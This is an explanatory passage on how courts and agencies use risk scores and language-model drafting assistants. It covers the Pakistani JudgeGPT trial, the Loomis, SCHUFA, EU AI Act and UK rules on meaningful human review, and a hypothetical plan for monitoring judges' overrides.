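Chinese courts have widely adopted software that finds similar past cases. De Oliveira discusses Shanghai's "206 System" in his work on AI that supports or replaces judicial decisions. In 2020, courts in Sabah and Sarawak, Malaysia, began using a tool that suggests sentences for some drug and rape offences.

A suggested prison term is easier to study than a draft ruling because an evaluator can measure how far the judge's sentence is from it. But as with risk scores, a close match doesn't show that the advice influenced the judge. *Comparing AI and Human judges* found a strong correlation between language models' sentences and those courts had imposed, although no judge had received the models' output as advice.

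### A trial with 1,559 judges

Few experiments have given practising judges a language model's advice. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent, while sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges. Like the comparison of Llama 3 with a Wisconsin judge, this experiment tested a model in place of a judge, so it doesn't show how a judge would use the model's advice.

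*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which took place in Pakistan. The researchers built an assistant called JudgeGPT from OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. Its answers cite passages that the judge can open. The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 trial judges to receive the tool with training in how to use it, 180 to receive it with a general course on technology and law, and 182 to take only the general course.

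The specific training greatly increased use. Judges who received it submitted about 212 prompts each on average, compared with 25 for those who took the general course. The training also taught judges to check sources and moved them from open-ended legal questions, where invented answers are more likely, toward improving and summarising text.

In nearly 60 percent of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal rule. In about a fifth, they seemed to have reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, they handed over more of the decision, for example by asking what the right ruling was or requesting a full opinion with little input of their own. These shares of prompts don't show how many rulings the tool influenced, because a judge might ask for an opinion and then discard it.

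The researchers estimate that districts with a typical share of trained judges resolved 6.3 percent more cases, with no rise in the appeal rate. The 6.3 percent estimate seems high. About 20 percent of judges in such a district had the tool and training, so if nobody else sped up, each of them would have had to resolve about 32 percent more cases. Yet trained judges logged in only about 60 times in 40 weeks. The appeal rate is a limited check on quality, because litigants have no reason to appeal over errors they never learn of. It is also too early to know how many rulings higher courts will reverse.

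The researchers also used a GPT model to compare opinions that each judge wrote before and after the trial. It rated the later opinion higher in 59 percent of comparisons for trained judges and 42 percent for the control group. A GPT model might be biased towards prose that another GPT model helped to write, but two Pakistani lawyers who didn't know which opinion was which agreed with the first model's ratings about 71 percent of the time. The main paper doesn't report how often the tool changed a ruling, and the researchers didn't plant errors to see whether judges would notice.

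### Law students and debt cases

Another experiment measured checking directly, but its participants were law students. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can give the creditor a default judgment after checking the paperwork. Research attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes for each case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 92 requests that the court had granted and found that six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

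They then trained 66 students and gave a random group of them an assistant that marked each legal requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the evidence. Students who had the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26 percent faster. Five of the seven requirements had any real defects, and the published rates for those five imply roughly these counts across 204 case reviews in each group:

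| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Real defects caught, of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Sound requirements wrongly rejected | 128 | 70 |

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. A court that approves nearly everything may not see the same gain, since it raises few false alarms to begin with. The students also had ten minutes per case, and the website marked any requirement they hadn't finished as satisfied. Some of the extra defects caught may therefore reflect faster work.

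Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong answers on requirements that students without the assistant had judged correctly. The quotations probably helped because a student could check a date against the page in seconds. A draft ruling on whether police had good reason to search a car would be much harder to check this way.

### Adapting the tests to text

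The debt study suggests a way to get something countable from text, by breaking it into separate points that a reviewer accepts or rejects. For a draft ruling, these could be the outcome, each legal ground, each disputed fact and each citation.

To test for anchoring, a court could randomly split cases into two groups. Judges would record a tentative ruling and their main reason before opening the draft in the first group, and read the draft first in the second. Suppose, hypothetically, that final rulings matched the draft's outcome in 70 of 100 cases in the first group and 82 of 100 in the second. Reading the draft first would have produced 12 more matching rulings. But writing down a view may itself make judges reluctant to change it, so they should decide a third group of cases without any draft.

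For a stronger test, an evaluator could take a closed case, have the model write one draft granting a motion and another denying it, and give each judge one of the drafts at random. If 60 percent of judges grant the motion after reading the first and 45 percent after reading the second, then which draft they read determined the ruling for at least 15 judges in every 100. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Daniel Ho and Olivia Martin, 2026) proposes a secure space, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test models, which would suit this kind of experiment.

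In live cases, the court should keep the prompt, the name and version of the model, the output, every later draft and the final ruling. The evaluator should compare the outcome and grounds first, then the facts and citations, and the wording last, because counting the words kept from the model's draft isn't enough to tell whether the judge followed its advice. A judge may keep 90 percent of the draft but reject its advice by changing "granted" to "denied" and rewriting one paragraph, or may rewrite every sentence but adopt the draft's conclusion without further thought.

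Planted errors should include kinds that a citation check would miss:

| Error planted in a closed case | How a reviewer could catch it |
|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | Look it up |
| A real case with the wrong outcome | Read the decision |
| A quotation with a "not" removed | Compare it with the original |
| A party's best argument left out | Read that party's brief |
| The wrong legal standard, with accurate citations | Work through the law independently |

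Some drafts should contain no planted errors, so that the evaluator can also measure false alarms. The evaluator should record who caught each error and whether the judge then reconsidered the outcome or only deleted the bad citation. Who caught it matters because a clerk may catch an error that the judge would have signed. Reviewers who catch 38 of 40 invented cases but only 10 of 40 missing arguments have an overall rate of 60 percent, which would hide the more serious weakness. Checking time also matters, because if a draft saves an hour of writing and a proper check takes 50 minutes, a busy judge has a strong reason to cut the check short.

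## Writing and monitoring rules for human review

Some laws require a person to check a tool's output, but few specify how thorough the check must be. Courts and agencies then have to decide what would prove that an official really reviewed a score, and a signature proves very little. Rules from Wisconsin, the European Union and the United Kingdom define the official's role differently, so each requires different evidence.

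### A score may count but not decide

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

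In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that sentencing him with the help of a secret formula violated due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. They must explain other factors that independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report containing a score must also carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.

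An evaluator can quickly check that the warning is in the file and that the transcript lists other factors, but neither shows how much the score mattered. Loomis's judge told him at sentencing that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. After Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said it "would have been exactly the same" without the tool. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. The judge may have been right, but he was defending his own decision, and nobody could test the claim. His other reasons also overlapped with the score, because COMPAS counts earlier arrests and failures on supervision.

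Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. A judge who relied on it would think differently from one who only considered it, but their transcripts could be the same. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. This would give an appeal court more to review, though she noted that her own court had asked the lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers. A trial judge with a full docket might just read out a standard paragraph, like the stock sentence Esthappan heard at the start of most bail hearings.

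The limits are also hard to reconcile. A judge may use a low score to divert someone from prison, but may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone. To obey both rules, a judge would have to treat a low score as a reason for leniency without treating a high score as a reason for prison. Virginia's judges apparently didn't do this, since they treated a missing tick as advice to incarcerate.

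Withholding the score in a random half of a judge's cases would give better evidence of compliance. If people with high scores got longer sentences when the judge saw the score than when it was withheld, the score would be affecting sentences, whatever reasons the judge gave in the transcripts.

### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal justice authorities. An organisation might try to avoid the restriction by having someone approve every automated recommendation without reviewing it.

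The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed part of this gap in a case about credit. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but not how it weighted her data, and said that lenders made the decisions. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the score worked. A prisoner could be left without an explanation in the same way if a judge relied on a prison service's rating.

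As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on the German court's factual finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. That finding alone doesn't show that the score caused the refusals, because a bank might have turned down the same people after reading their bank statements.

To show that officials don't draw strongly on a score, an agency should compare their decisions about similar people who have different scores or no score. ICE's software change in 2017 produced such a comparison by accident. The judgment doesn't set a limit on how much influence a score may have. In Kentucky, the recommendation changed about 15 in every 100 bail decisions, a large effect but far from "almost all cases".

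*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to a breach of Article 22. The article's wording has been under debate, but a draft compromise among member states dropped a proposal to weaken it, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

### Tools that people can oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly governs how high-risk systems are designed. Companies that make these systems, which include many used in policing, migration, public benefits and courts, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A simple points table may not count as AI under the Act, so some of the tools judges use most could fall outside it.

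These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national oversight. The regulation also softened a general duty on training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff in learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

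Before the launch, an agency could give trained staff some closed cases with wrong scores and count how many they catch. This would be more convincing evidence of human review than showing that the software has an override button and that staff attended a course, since both could be true in an office where nobody ever rejects a score. The agency should also show what happened to people who overrode the tool, because officials who expect trouble for overriding it aren't really free to do so.

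### Meaningful human involvement

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 with a looser rule. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in full effect since February 5, 2026, organisations can make many significant decisions automatically as long as they tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

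The safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision, so an agency that wants to avoid them has a reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do. Under a parallel rule, police and other law enforcement bodies can leave out the safeguards for reasons such as public security if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable.

The intelligence services face a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who approved a thousand results without reading them would pass this test but should fail the ordinary one.

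The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the ordinary test in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should have the authority to change the result, be trained to understand the system, consider the relevant facts, and act before the decision takes effect. These conditions apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Entering data doesn't count as involvement in the decision, so a clerk who types in answers and then carries out the system's decision would not meet the test.

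The ICO also tells organisations to keep a record of how a person took part. A box marked "reviewed" would not show this. The record should show which documents the official opened, when they opened them, and what they thought might justify a different result. Even then, a reviewer could meet all the ICO's criteria and still approve every wrong score, because the criteria cover the reviewer's powers and conduct but not the results. Court rules that tell judges to verify a language model's draft have the same weakness. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) says there is already evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

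### Can reviewers do what the rules assume?

Ben Green, who ran the experiment with Chen on race and risk scores, argues that most of these rules wrongly assume people can recognize and correct an algorithm's mistakes. For his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and concluded from the research that people mostly can't do this. He argues that the promise of human review then does harm, because it makes a faulty or controversial tool look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the reviewer.

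Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval.

The evidence is more mixed than Green suggests and doesn't support a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than their tool, while child welfare staff in Allegheny County and Colorado had better results. These differences support asking each agency to test its own staff, since good results in one office are weak evidence of how another will do.

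Green's point about legitimacy would hold even if some reviewers did their job well. In Loomis's case, the judges had serious doubts about COMPAS and responded by attaching a warning for other judges to read. Courts could then keep using a tool that nobody had validated in their state. Green's remedy can also go wrong, since public consultation in Pennsylvania helped produce a sentencing tool that judges ignored.

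There is also a reason to keep a human reviewer even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. A defendant can tell a judge something that nobody thought to put on the form, and the judge can ask about it. Alonzo Allen had that chance before Louisiana's parole board, while Calvin Alexander, with the same score, lost his parole hearing when the law changed. Unlike a formula, a judge can also be made to explain a decision to a higher court, or lose an election over it.

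This argument supports a real hearing rather than a brief review like Harris County's or a file-based one like Utah's. Being answerable to the public also has drawbacks. The mid-Atlantic judges, for example, detained more people after a shocking case.

Green's argument is compatible with this one. A court can keep a judge so that defendants have someone to talk to, without claiming that the judge makes a bad tool safe. The court would then have to test the tool separately.

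### How strongly to recommend

Showing officials only a prediction leaves the policy choice to each of them. This suits decisions where they have good information of their own, as Colorado's staff did. A recommendation works better for carrying out a policy that lawmakers have chosen, such as releasing more people on low-level charges, because every judge can see from it what that policy is. Recommendations also let an agency change policy by changing the software, as ICE did. A rule that allows them should therefore require the agency to publish the cutoffs and announce any change before it takes effect.

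*Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, by the law professor Christopher Slobogin, makes the strongest case for treating a tool's result as more than advice. He proposes that courts normally detain people before trial only if a well-validated tool rates them high risk. The developers should train the tool on local data and re-evaluate it regularly. A judge could depart from its result only on extremely persuasive evidence, such as evidence that a man has threatened to kill his wife, or that a man who missed court before now has a job and a car he didn't have then.

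Part of his evidence comes from a San Francisco study of 2,298 arrestees:

| Share recommended for detention, or detained | Hispanic | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment | 9% | 24% | 17% |
| Probation department | 27% | 39% | 43% |
| Judges | 52% | 58% | 65% |

The tool recommended detaining a smaller share of Black than white arrestees, while the judges detained a larger share. Slobogin thinks this suggests that a presumption could reduce bias. The difference could also reflect facts about the cases that the tool leaves out, though it is hard to see why those facts would increase detention so much more for Black and Hispanic people. He also reports that releases rose from 29 to 61 percent after the tool was introduced. That figure must measure something other than the judges' decisions in the table, unless the judges released nearly everyone outside these three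 groups.

He also argues that judges drift back toward detention unless they have to follow the tool, citing Kentucky, where release rates rose and then fell again. But Kentucky's recommendation was already presumptive, though judges could easily override it, so the case is evidence that the effect of a weak presumption fades. It is still unknown whether the effect of a strong one would last.

The cutoff matters even more under a strong presumption. Slobogin suggests that long detention should require something close to the certainty police need for an arrest, which judges in one survey put at about 45 percent on average. In the Public Safety Assessment's original data, 48 percent of people with a score of 5 were arrested again, so the 21-year-old shoplifter described at the start would be just above that threshold. In two New Mexico districts, only about 40 percent of felony defendants with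 the top score were arrested again, so the same standard would not allow anyone there to be detained for risk of rearrest. A court that skipped local validation could therefore detain many people whom the rule was meant to release.

Critics object that a presumption ignores people's stories. Slobogin replies that judges interpret the same story differently. A hard childhood may make one judge sympathetic and lead another to expect more crime. Judges may also find middle-class defendants easier to understand. And they rarely write down why they detained someone, whereas anyone can read the factors in a points table. This is a good argument for limiting how much stories count, but a weaker one for refusing to hear them, since his own example of the man with the new job and car depends on somebody asking about them.

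*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, found that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. Judges who often followed them released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did. Recidivism rates did not differ between the two groups of defendants, and racial gaps in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more.

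Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the reluctant judges followed the advice more often, courts could release more people and narrow racial gaps without affecting public safety. They compared everyone assigned to each group of judges, which is better than comparing only the people released. The estimate still assumes that reluctant judges would get the same results as willing ones if they changed their habits, and it does not cover following advice to detain. A judge who ignored the tool but released just as many people might do equally well, so the finding supports more release at least as much as it supports presumptive scores.

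### Rules for overrides

A court that lets officials depart from the advice can still regulate how they do it:

| Rule | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Other people can review the decision | Agreeing becomes the easier choice |
| A cap on overrides | Officials can't ignore the tool entirely | Nobody knows the right rate |
| Supervisor approval | A second person may catch a bad override | The supervisor never sees bad agreements |
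| A view recorded before the score | It shows what the advice changed | It takes time, and officials may cling to their first view |
| Wider discretion for officials with good records | It leaves judgment to people who use it well | It takes years of data to identify them |

Requirements to give reasons or get a supervisor's approval usually apply only to overrides, which puts pressure on officials to agree, as in Allegheny County and at ICE. A court could remove much of this pressure by also requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements and having supervisors review that sample.

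Caps on departures from the tool are harder to fix. Suppose officials have a good reason to depart in 20 of every 100 cases. Under Virginia's 15 percent guideline, they would have to leave five mistakes uncorrected or correct them unofficially, through notes and adjusted answers. Wisconsin's corrections department expected staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases, according to guidance quoted by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. This was a prediction, but staff who know the figure may treat it as a limit. An unusual rate of disagreement is better used as a reason to read the files.

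The mid-Atlantic study found lasting differences in skill among judges, but a court would struggle to identify the best ones reliably enough to give them wider discretion. The judges in the study released only about 500 people each in three and a half years. If 15 percent of a judge's 500 released defendants commit misconduct, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, which is more than the average gap between the judges and the tool. Narrowing it to one point would take almost 5,000 releases. Defendants could also fairly complain if the rules in their case depended on which judge they got. A court could more easily use judges' track records to choose who trains new judges.

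### A monitoring plan for an invented court

Suppose a court randomly assigns 800 bail cases a quarter to four judges in one county. A points table recommends releasing 640 of the defendants and detaining 160. The release recommendation is presumptive and the detention recommendation is advisory. Judges have to justify an override only when they detain someone the table recommends releasing, because the court can check lenient overrides against what defendants do after release.

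For each case, the software keeps:

- The answers behind the score, every later edit and who made it.
- The version of the tool, the cutoffs in force and the recommendation.
- The time when the judge opened the report, the decision and the reasons.
- Whether the defendant or a lawyer spoke.
- The date when the defendant actually left jail, and any missed court date or new arrest.

In a random tenth of cases, the judge records an initial decision before seeing the software's score, then makes the final decision as usual. Comparing these initial decisions with the final decisions in the other cases shows roughly how much the score changes judges' decisions. This works even if recording an initial decision makes judges stick to it, because the final decisions come from cases where they didn't record one.

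The results for one quarter might look like this:

| Measure | Result | Review if | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained despite advice to release | 96 of 640 (15%) | Any judge exceeds 25% | Set bail that the defendant can't pay and record it as release |
| Released despite advice to detain | 40 of 160 (25%) | The court falls below 5% | Make a few overrides for show |
| Decisions matching the advice, past year | 78% of first views, 83% of ordinary decisions | The gap exceeds 15 points | Guess the score before recording a view |
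| Detained despite advice to release, by race | 18% of Black and 13% of white defendants | The gap over a year exceeds the margin of error | Leave race blank on the form |
| Edited answers that changed the advice | 9 of 800 | More than 16 | Settle on the convenient answer before typing it |
| Wrong scores caught in closed test cases | 26 of 40 | Fewer than 20 | Tell colleagues which files are tests |
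| Misconduct after release against advice, past year | 48 of 160 (30%) | It reaches the tool's predicted 40% | Detain anyone doubtful to protect the figure |

The court should fix these thresholds before it sees any results, or officials will be tempted to choose ones that they already meet.

This quarter, the four judges each received 160 release recommendations and detained 12, 14, 26 and 44 people against that advice. The last judge's rate of 27.5 percent triggers a review. A judge whose true rate was 15 percent would exceed the threshold by chance less than once in a thousand quarters, so her rate probably reflects a real difference, though it doesn't show that she is wrong.

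A reviewer from outside the court reads 20 cases in which a judge overrode the recommendation and 20 in which she followed it. Suppose that most of the overrides involve domestic violence charges, which the points table treats like any other violent charge. The other judges may be missing a real danger, or she may be too cautious. The court could check what happened after the other judges released similar defendants and, if she turns out to be right, change the framework for everyone. Telling her to get her override rate below 25 percent would not have shown the court whether she was right.

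One quarter of data is too little to judge the racial gap, because five points is within the margin of error of about six. A year of data would shrink the margin to about three points, so if the gap were still five points, the court would have to examine it. It should compare similar defendants who came before the same judge, as with Kentucky's racial gap.

Some of the gaming would show up elsewhere in the records. If a judge started setting unaffordable bail instead of ordering detention, her override rate would fall, but her defendants would still be in jail a week later. The court should count anyone still in jail after two days as detained. If staff warned each other about the test files, they would catch far more errors in those files than in live cases. Guessing the score is harder to detect, because an experienced judge can do it without meaning to. One sign would be that judges' first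 views in cases near the cutoff match the advice much more often than they used to.

The measures could also harm the people they are meant to protect. A judge can improve her figure in the last row of the table by releasing only the safest people, because that figure leaves out the people she detains. The court should read that row together with the second row, and investigate if misconduct and lenient overrides both fall. For the same reason, it should not base pay, promotion or discipline on any single figure.

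The plan also needs a rule for dropping the tool. Here the advice seems to change about five decisions in every 100, with a margin of error of nearly five, so after a year the court can barely tell whether the advice has any net effect. The court could decide in advance to switch the tool off after two years if it still can't distinguish the net effect from zero and the sampled judges rarely change their first views in either direction. Switching it off would save the cost of scoring and stop judges from citing a score that had made no difference to their decisions.
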